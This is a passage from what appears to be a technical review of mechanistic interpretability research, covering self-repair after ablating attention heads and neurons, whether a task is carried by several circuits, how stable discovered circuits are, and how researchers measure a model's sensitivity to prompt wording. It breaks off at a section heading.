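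The method has less support outside this circuit. A head's score correlated positively with its separately measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues looked for heads missing from circuits that continue repeated text. The heads they selected did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next most typical heads for the task in only five.

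### Repair as released opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu dispute the idea that repair involves recruiting other components. They point out that an ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that has been responding in proportion to its input all along. They therefore varied the signal by degrees.

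They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has the activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ (a − a′)/2

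where λ is the dose. At a dose of 1 the neuron has its normal value, and at −1 it has the value for the partner statement. At 0 it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading.

In an ordinary ablation, the experimenter does not choose the dose. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which goes well past the neuron's value on the false one. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Replacing the activation with the neuron's average output works better for most pairs, but for some it gave doses as extreme as 5.1.

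At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the right verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of most parts was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is the slope. A part with positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and a part with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as that signal weakens.

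One neuron in Mistral 7B has an "own" value of about −0.40 on true statements and a slope of about −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.80, which lowers the margin for the right verdict. When the core's signal is gone, it contributes −0.40. The margin is therefore 0.40 higher than if the neuron had not responded, and an experimenter would record this as repair, even though the neuron still lowers the margin, only by less.

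The experiment covered 81 directions downstream of a core, most of them the outputs of single neurons. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Seven of the other 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, with a typical error of 9 per cent of a direction's range. Slopes tended to be steeper where a direction's input weights were better aligned with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the coupling is a property of the trained weights rather than a product of the experiment.

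The straight line is only an approximation. A slight curve through the same three doses predicted the intermediate ones more accurately, and the response levelled off at doses beyond −1. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other parts of a model. The main experiment covers one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

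They repeated the test on the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, varying the signal in two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten heads in later layers fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. One of the negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Callum McDougall and colleagues found in 2023 that this head suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress once the name movers stop promoting "Mary". The seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues list as backups had much shallower slopes, from −0.13 to −0.004, and two of these were too small to distinguish from zero.

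### What is left of the dormant spare

Little evidence so far supports the idea that networks contain spares that do nothing until another part fails. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in GPT-2 as dormant, but they measured these heads contributing 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were gone. The contribution grew as the researchers removed the name movers one by one, which fits a gradual response better than a sudden one. The definition of a counterweight concerns only the slope, so a head that always supports the right answer, "Mary", is still a counterweight if it supports "Mary" more strongly as the name movers weaken.

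Other evidence for backups is consistent with either a sudden or a gradual response. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Damage greater than the sum could mean that each group steps in for the other, but a gradual response can also produce it. Suppose the name movers contribute s = 2 to the margin and the backups contribute 1.6 − 0.5s, or 0.6, for an intact margin of 2.6. Removing the name movers lowers the margin by 1.0 and removing the backups lowers it by 0.6, but removing both lowers it by 2.6, about 1.6 times the sum, even though nothing switches on. Freezing the backups at their original outputs doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because it blocks both kinds of response.

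The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 in Gong and colleagues' experiment, but the slopes of the seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues list add up to only about 0.32. Some gap is expected because the teams disabled different sets of name movers and measured contributions differently. The gap could also mean that backups respond more than proportionally when a signal disappears completely. Either way, the circuit has spare capacity, because the backups can supply the name when the name movers cannot.

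Image classifiers also seem to have spare capacity that removing a single part does not reveal. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) mainly studies a classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence. Replacing one block's output with its average lowered the smallest version's accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Kousar and Zia then added a disturbance of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled its numbers so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount. Most of the loss from removing a single block therefore came from disturbing the residual stream at a sensitive point, not from losing the block's information.

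Removing all blocks of one type together lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Some compounding is normal, because an image classifier makes no error until a disturbance exceeds its margin. But shuffled disturbances of the same size compounded much less, so the blocks must jointly carry information that the network can do without from any one of them but not from all. The result for single blocks does not hold for every architecture. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance did.

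### How much of the damage reaches the output

If repair comes from several sources, it should be possible to measure each one. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this for the task with Mary and John. They damaged the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the result as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the damaged heads no longer make.
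- R is the release of suppression, or how much less the heads that suppress the leading name now subtract.
- B is the backup response, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers.
- N is the effect of the final normalisation.
- H, the harm, is the resulting fall in the margin.

The equation holds by definition, so the findings are the sizes of its terms. Gupta and colleagues compared six models from Pythia, a family of open research models all trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, offset all of a 0.5-logit deficit and ended with a margin about 0.05 above normal. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained as harm.

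A second experiment used new prompts and a deficit of about 0.8. The last two columns show the harm when the researchers also froze certain heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not respond.

| Pythia model | D | R | B | N | H | H, backup heads frozen | H, backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
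| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered completely, but more than half of the deficit remained in the three larger ones, so the change with size looks more like a step than a steady trend. In the 410M model, the repair came mainly from released suppression, of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues describe. In the 1B and 1.4B models, nearly all of it came from other components.

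Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for the role of suppression. In the 410M model, the suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the margin. In the 12B model they subtract about 0.2, so there is less suppression to release. In the four smaller models, the margin also rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. The researchers suggest that small models overshoot and need correcting, and that large models form the answer more precisely. The evidence is tentative, because the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

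The larger models still have backup responses. Freezing 34 responding heads in the 12B model raised the harm by 0.30, even though the net response of all its undamaged heads (apart from the suppressing ones) was only 0.07. Many of the individual changes may cancel out, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. To find out what triggers the backups, they blocked the damaged heads' signal only at the backups' inputs. The backups hardly responded, so they seem to react to wider changes in the network and not simply to the missing signal.

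These results come from one retrieval task with templated sentences and one training run per model size. The harm is also too small to cause wrong answers, because the 12B model's normal margin for the right name is about 4.3 and falls by only 0.38. The same pattern appeared when the researchers stored the retrieval heads' weights at low precision instead of removing the heads. A larger model may also need less compensation if more of its heads do the same job. Gupta and colleagues counted 389 retrieval heads in the 12B model and 98 in the 410M model, although the count did not rise steadily with size. They did not test whether these heads are interchangeable.

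### Recovery from damaged prompts

In ordinary use, errors in the prompt are far more common than damage to the network. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) investigated what happens inside a model when part of its input is missing or wrong. They trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted between 10 and 90 per cent of the numbers in the test sequences. With 40 per cent of the numbers corrupted, a ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time.

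To find where the recovery took place, Garg and Beck ran the model on a corrupted sequence and patched in activations from the clean one. In the first layer, patching a corrupted position changed the logit of the right answer about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more. In the late layers, nearly all the effect came from patching the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift. Switching off all eight heads in any one layer of the small model barely reduced its accuracy on average, so the recovery does not seem to depend on a single layer.

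The state at the last position also differed between successes and failures. In the small model, the cosine similarity between the corrupted and clean states stayed near 0.95 when the model recovered but fell to about 0.40 by the final layer when it failed. Garg and Beck then moved the state gradually from its clean value towards its corrupted one. For the first quarter of the way, the change in the logit was close to a straight-line estimate in both groups. By the end, the estimate was about eight times as far off for failures as for successes. This resembles the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found, in which the output changes little until the internal state crosses a boundary. However, the non-linearity may accompany failure without causing it, since a failure usually involves a large change in the logit anyway.

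Some of the redundancy in these experiments is in the input. A sequence of 100 numbers that rises by the same step each time contains that step 99 times, so the model can lose many numbers and still work out the step. The tests on language models, which covered reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions, have a related weakness. Garg and Beck generally counted a prompt as repaired if the model answered correctly despite the damage, even if the lost words did not matter. Deleting words or replacing them with words such as "the" did the most harm, scrambled spelling did less, and irrelevant sentences did the least.

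Recovery was partly predictable from the last token's state after the first layer, which a simple classifier used to rank failures above successes with a score of about 0.78. Training also improved recovery. After further training on sequences with half of their numbers corrupted, the small model tolerated 90 per cent corruption instead of 40 at the same accuracy, and it remained almost perfect on clean sequences. The training added no heads or layers, so the model's tolerance must depend on what it learned as well as on how many parts it has.

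### Whether repair steadies answers under rewording

Wang and colleagues also changed the prompts and found that a network that compensates for removed parts can still make errors when the wording changes. They inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt. This does not affect who receives the drink, but both names now occur twice. The average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent before. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the margin rose slightly above 3.55.

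Removing the three name movers therefore cut the circuit's margin by 5 per cent, while adding one harmless sentence cut it by 65 per cent. This is probably because the backups replace only the last step, copying a name to the output, and do not help when the model receives a misleading signal about which name to copy. Wang and colleagues caution that they do not fully understand how the added sentence takes effect, and adding a sentence is a larger change than rewording one. Still, the example illustrates the limit on averaging described earlier, which is that copies give little protection against an error they all share.

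Counterweights might do more, because they act on every prompt. Suppose the core contributes s to the margin, the counterweights subtract 0.6s, and the rest of the network adds 1. When s is 2, the margin is 1.8. If a rewording halves s, the margin falls by 0.4, to 1.4. Without the counterweights it would fall by 1, from 3 to 2. The counterweights make the margin less sensitive to the core's signal, but also smaller. A disturbance of −2 that does not pass through the core would flip the answer with the counterweights (1.8 − 2 = −0.2) but not without them (3 − 2 = 1). Whether counterweights make answers more stable overall therefore depends on where a rewording takes effect.

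A spare that starts only when the core has failed would not help with the milder change, which leaves half of the core's signal in place. Garg and Beck's experiments are closer to the conditions that users create, but they test misspelt or missing words rather than paraphrases, in which every word is intact and only the phrasing differs.

Researchers could directly test what counterweights do when a question is reworded. They would record the core's activation under two wordings, convert the difference into a dose, and check whether the counterweights' contributions followed the lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted. They could then run the second wording with the counterweights frozen at their outputs from the first, to measure how much the counterweights' response had steadied the margin.

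## Whether one task is carried by several circuits

The repair experiments removed parts of a network and measured how the rest responded. Circuit discovery instead removes as much as possible while the model can still do a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* and found two circuits in GPT-2 that have few connections in common, although both choose the right name on every test prompt in the Mary and John task. If GPT-2 really has two complete ways of choosing "Mary", a change of wording could make it switch from one to the other. But even if the model does the task in only one way, a search can return two circuits because of arbitrary choices in the search or different example prompts.

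### How circuit discovery works

The researcher first draws the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects each node to every later node that receives its output through the residual stream. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. The researcher also needs pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt and a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the task.

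ACDC, a method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through the edges one at a time. It replaces the signal on an edge with its value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If the change is below a threshold τ, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. The edges that remain clean at the end form the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved τ one step up or down, the size of the circuit changed by a factor of two to three.

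ACDC is slow, so many researchers use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted signals by the slope of the output with respect to the edge's signal, then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. Researchers can also give every edge an on-off switch and train all the switches together, with a reward for right answers and a penalty for each edge left on.

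A circuit found by any method should pass two checks. The model should still do the task when only the circuit's edges are intact, and it should fail when only those edges are disabled. Passing both checks doesn't rule out that a different circuit would pass them too, though researchers often describe a circuit that passes as "the" circuit for the task.

### Why a search can return different circuits

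Suppose edges X and Y both carry information that leads to "Rome". In an OR-like arrangement either edge is enough, while in an AND-like arrangement both are needed. The necessity and sufficiency tests described earlier (also called noising and denoising) each miss one of these arrangements, and pruning edges one at a time creates another problem.

| Arrangement | Noising X alone | Denoising X alone | Pruning one edge at a time |
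|---|---|---|---|
| OR-like | "Rome" survives, so X looks unimportant | "Rome" returns, so X looks important | Removes the edge it tests first and keeps the other |
| AND-like | "Rome" is lost, so X looks important | "Rome" stays lost, so X looks unimportant | Keeps both edges |

In the OR-like case, a search that tests X first removes it, because Y still supplies "Rome". The search must then keep Y, because nothing else does. If it tests Y first, it keeps X instead. Both circuits pass the sufficiency check, and neither shows that the other exists.

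Sampling noise can have the same result. If τ is 0.01 and removing an edge changes the output by 0.009 on one set of prompts and 0.011 on another, the edge will be missing from the first circuit and present in the second, even though the model is the same.

Two different circuits found for the same task may reflect separate mechanisms, interchangeable edges within one mechanism, or an accident of sampling. Repeating the search on fresh prompts of the same kind shows how much sampling contributes. Running each circuit on the prompts that produced the other shows whether they do the same job. But to establish that the model has two independent routes, a researcher has to disable each one in turn and check that the other still produces the answer.

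### Different algorithms for the same sum

Small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around, can learn genuinely different solutions. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two of them, the clock and the pizza. Both place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. The clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

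cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends on a + b, so the line identifies the sum. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The score for a candidate answer c is proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is largest for the right answer. The first, which the clock algorithm lacks, can shrink the signal almost to zero. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 1, the first factor is 0.999 for 15 + 16 but only 0.03 for 1 + 30, although both equal 31. At a frequency of 2, it is 0.999 for 1 + 30. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that inputs with a weak signal at one frequency have a strong signal at another. With too few, two sums with the same answer could have very different margins.

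Small changes in a network's settings or random starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned for a task, and some networks ran several algorithms for the same task in parallel.

Several paths do not necessarily back each other up, though. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the sum at about 92 while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together these give 95. Neither result is enough alone, because 94 also fits the estimate and 85 also ends in 5. This is closer to an AND-like arrangement, in which damage to either path could cause a wrong answer.

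### Many explanations of a tiny network

Even a network small enough to search completely can have many valid explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested every possible circuit in the network. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in several ways.

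They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent each one's intermediate values. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the intermediate steps differ. They swapped the activations of those neurons between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. For both algorithms, they found several places in the network where the output matched the prediction every time.

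This result shows that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but XOR is an extreme case because its four possible inputs rule out few explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that, in similar small networks, simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits around a single causal pathway. Wider hidden layers also produced significantly more equivalent circuits, whereas training methods that encourage sparse connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

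### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in a language model. They trained on-off switches for GPT-2's edges, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit they had already found. The two circuits they compare in detail have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, whereas two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. As the researchers collected 20 good circuits, the set of edges common to all of them steadily shrank. One circuit had only three edges, and for each of the three, they could still find another good circuit that did not use it.

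Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that researchers find by ablation. Their measurements give some reason to doubt this. With the first circuit's edges removed, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit worked independently of the first, the model should have kept answering correctly. Perhaps the 96 edges it shares with the first are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

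The search may also create a solution that the intact model does not use. Training the switches is itself a form of learning, and it can work well even when the network's weights are untrained. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues found that a large image classifier with random weights contained a subnetwork about as accurate as a smaller trained classifier. The test in GPT-2 is also easy, since a circuit passes whenever it gives the right name a higher probability than one wrong name. These circuits do show that a mechanism can be sufficient for a task without being the only one, but not that the model could lose one and still do the task with another.

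### Circuits that only look specialised

Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated whether circuits with different edges do different things. In their main task, copying, a model receives five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and it should continue with the sixth. The rule does not depend on which words appear, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task. They ran ACDC three times each on four frequency bands and a mixture of them, with new words each time. Doing this in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave 75 circuits.

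The circuits at first seemed to be specialised by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger.

To test the effect of these differences, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. The table gives these gains in percentage points.

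| Pythia model | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions | Share of circuit accuracy those edges recover alone | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 51% | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 36% | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 39% | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 27% | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Edges that seemed to serve only rare words raised accuracy nearly as much on common words, where they should have been of little use. Adding an equal number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialisation".

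In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the circuit's accuracy. Including every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in all four models above 70 million parameters. Interchangeable edges would produce this pattern. If each circuit needs one edge from a group, but not always the same one, then counting only the edges that appear every time excludes too many. The 14 per cent figure therefore does not necessarily mean that each circuit depends on what makes it different.

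Repeated searches within one band support this interpretation. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, but across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on test prompts from another draw was 0.99 to 1.02 times its accuracy on those from its own draw. The researchers also replaced the model's internal state at the last word with the state from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time, practically as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

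A failure to find specialisation means little unless the tests can detect it when it exists. The small transformers described earlier, which copied under one cue and answered from memory under another, were trained to check this. In the six that had separate components for the two rules, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, where 1 means identical sets of edges, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate routes in a small network that has them, but they might not do so in a large pretrained model.

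The Pythia circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. This is probably because the circuits for common words are smaller and lack some edges that help with harder cases. One mechanism can also run differently on different inputs. The model settled on its final prediction 78 to 90 per cent of the way through its layers for rare words, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common ones.

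ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so it would miss two circuits that use the same edge at different words. Many studies evaluate circuits even more coarsely, by keeping all the outgoing edges of every selected component. In the Pythia models, this raised the apparent accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 points, which could hide that an important edge was missing.

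In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, the circuits also had different edges but similar function. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that sampling noise and interchangeable edges both contribute to the differences between circuits. Their results are also compatible with several independent routes in the model, but they did not run the multi-circuit ablations that would establish this.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

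The interpretability company Goodfire reported in 2026 that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary in three smaller models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

The questions had two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then find his father's killer. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In this example, the answer counted as flipped if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar". Replacing all 12 neurons flipped 28 of the 32 answers, while replacing 12 random neurons flipped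 none.

Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, few enough to test all of them. The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that flipped the *Lion King* answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. Among the questions that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

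Such disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen and calls the comparison exploratory. He also identified the disjoint subsets from the scores and did not check whether the models would generate the flipped answers.

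We should expect some relationship with the margin. Suppose replacing any one of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, replacing any five neurons flips the answer, and there are enough neurons for two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons are the same in both cases, so the difference does not depend on how many circuits the model has. The measured effects roughly added up in this way, although replacing a subset typically had about 80 per cent of the effect predicted by summing its neurons' separate effects.

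These subsets are also different ways to break the right answer, rather than different ways to produce it. If disturbing either of two groups loses "Scar", the answer depends on both, in an AND-like arrangement. If the groups were spares for each other, the model would lose the answer only when both were disturbed. The comparison is not exact, because the replacement adds evidence for "Simba" as well as removing evidence for "Scar". Still, having many disjoint flipping subsets is a sign of fragility.

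Yavuz also applied the same subsets to rephrased questions. The ranking of all the subsets by effect barely changed, with a typical rank correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 in each model. The same neurons had little effect on unrelated questions. The models therefore seem to rely on much the same neurons across these rewordings. However, the test included only rewordings for which the original answer still led by at least 1, so it did not cover rewordings that make the model fail.

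A further experiment showed that a group of neurons may not carry relevant information even when zeroing it has a larger effect than zeroing random neurons. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed hardly anything, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. The model's performance depended on these activations, but there was no evidence that they contained information about the particular city.

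### Unstable explanations and unstable models

A discovered circuit can change completely while the model's weights and answers stay the same. This instability is in the explanation and is separate from prompt sensitivity. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured it in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by repeating edge attribution on altered sets of prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

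In one test they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, so that each left out about 37 per cent of the original prompts. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for freshly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, so there is no evidence here that the models systematically switched mechanisms when the wording changed. However, each of these circuits summarises many prompts. Gabriel Franco and colleagues found in 2026 that circuits traced for single prompts in the task with Mary and John fall into families according to the prompt template.

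Some of the variation begins before the search chooses any edges. In GPT-2, the exact effect of an edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The fast estimates varied even more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean. When a search keeps only the highest-scoring edges, small differences between these scores can produce visibly different circuits. Changing the search settings had a larger effect, in some cases reducing the Jaccard index below 0.1.

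The index can exaggerate differences between very small circuits. Two circuits of seven edges that have six in common score only 0.75. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 33 edges, and those for the Mary and John task disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Differences between circuits that reproduce the model so poorly reveal little about how the model works. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable estimates are consistent with there being several valid circuits but do not prove it.

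One remedy is to keep only the components that a search selects reliably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run any discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the example data and count how often it selects each component. A component enters the circuit only if its selection rate is reliably above a threshold t. With 99.9 per cent confidence, these components then remain in the circuit after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is the whole-number part of

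log(1.5 − t) / log(p)

and p is the probability of leaving out each example. With their usual settings for images, a t of 0.95 and a p of 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. Leaving out more examples extends it, at the risk of giving the search too little data.

On three tasks in GPT-2, the certified circuits had 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges than ordinary ones and were still right on every prompt of the familiar kind. If two edges were interchangeable and the search chose each half of the time, neither would reach the threshold, and a circuit that needed one of them would fail. GPT-2 therefore seems to have, for each task, at least one sufficient set of edges that the search finds almost every time. The guarantee does not rule out other sufficient sets, because the search could miss the same alternative every time.

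In an image classifier, certified circuits for single classes reached 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits and 78 per cent for the full network. Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to removing misleading features, such as a wrist in a picture of a watch. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit biased towards answering "watch" would also score well.

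Studies of individual features also suggest that a core set stays the same while others vary. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features in Google's Gemma-2-2B make concepts such as toxicity detectable inside the model. The graphs for different prompts and layers shared a core of features but differed outside it.

Circuits can also differ between separately trained copies of a model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers repeatedly from different random starts and matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. They measured similarity by comparing how the heads distributed their attention over 100 prompts. In one eight-layer model, similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but dropped to about 0.7 in the fifth. Across model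 designs, similarity was generally lowest in the middle layers, and it declined as prompts became longer.

The residual stream was more consistent between copies than the heads that contribute to it, although the two comparisons used different measures of similarity. Heads in separately trained copies may therefore make different individual contributions that add up to similar totals. Applying weight decay separately from the gradient update during training made the heads of deeper models more consistent, usually with little change in accuracy. The variation that Bali and colleagues measured matters when applying a circuit found in one model to another, but it cannot make a single trained model change its answer when a user rewords a question.

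## How much model outputs depend on wording and format

Estimates of how much rewording a prompt changes a model's accuracy range from almost nothing to 76 percentage points. Some of this range reflects real differences between models and kinds of rewording, but much of it comes from how researchers choose prompts, mark answers and summarise results. That part can be explained without reference to the network's internals.

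### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure of sensitivity to format is the spread, the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when it takes the same test in several equivalent formats. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) use this measure in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*.

Another measure is the share of questions whose answer changes. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, calculate it as

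(1/N) Σ 1[at least two prompts give different answers to question i], summing over all N questions

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Researchers can also compare the log probability of the right answer under two prompts, ln p₁ − ln p₂, which registers changes too small to alter the answer.

In the table, three invented models answer four two-option questions. The upper rows give the probability of the right answer under one format and then under another.

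| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.98, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Question 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.98, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Question 3 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.98, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Question 4 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.98, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Spread in accuracy | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| Share of answers that change | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average size of the change in log probability | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

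Model A changes every answer, but its accuracy stays at 50 per cent, so its spread is zero. Model B never changes an answer, although its logit margin falls from 3.9 to 0.4 and a small further disturbance could flip all four. Model C has the largest spread, but only because two of its answers were close to a tie.

Testing more prompts can increase the spread and the share of changed answers but cannot reduce them, so a figure from ten formats is not comparable with one from a hundred. Some changed answers are also reasonable responses to differences in what the prompts emphasise. Kim and colleagues, for example, asked models how two sentences relate, using prompts that emphasised agreement, contradiction or missing information.

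### From Llama 2 to frontier models

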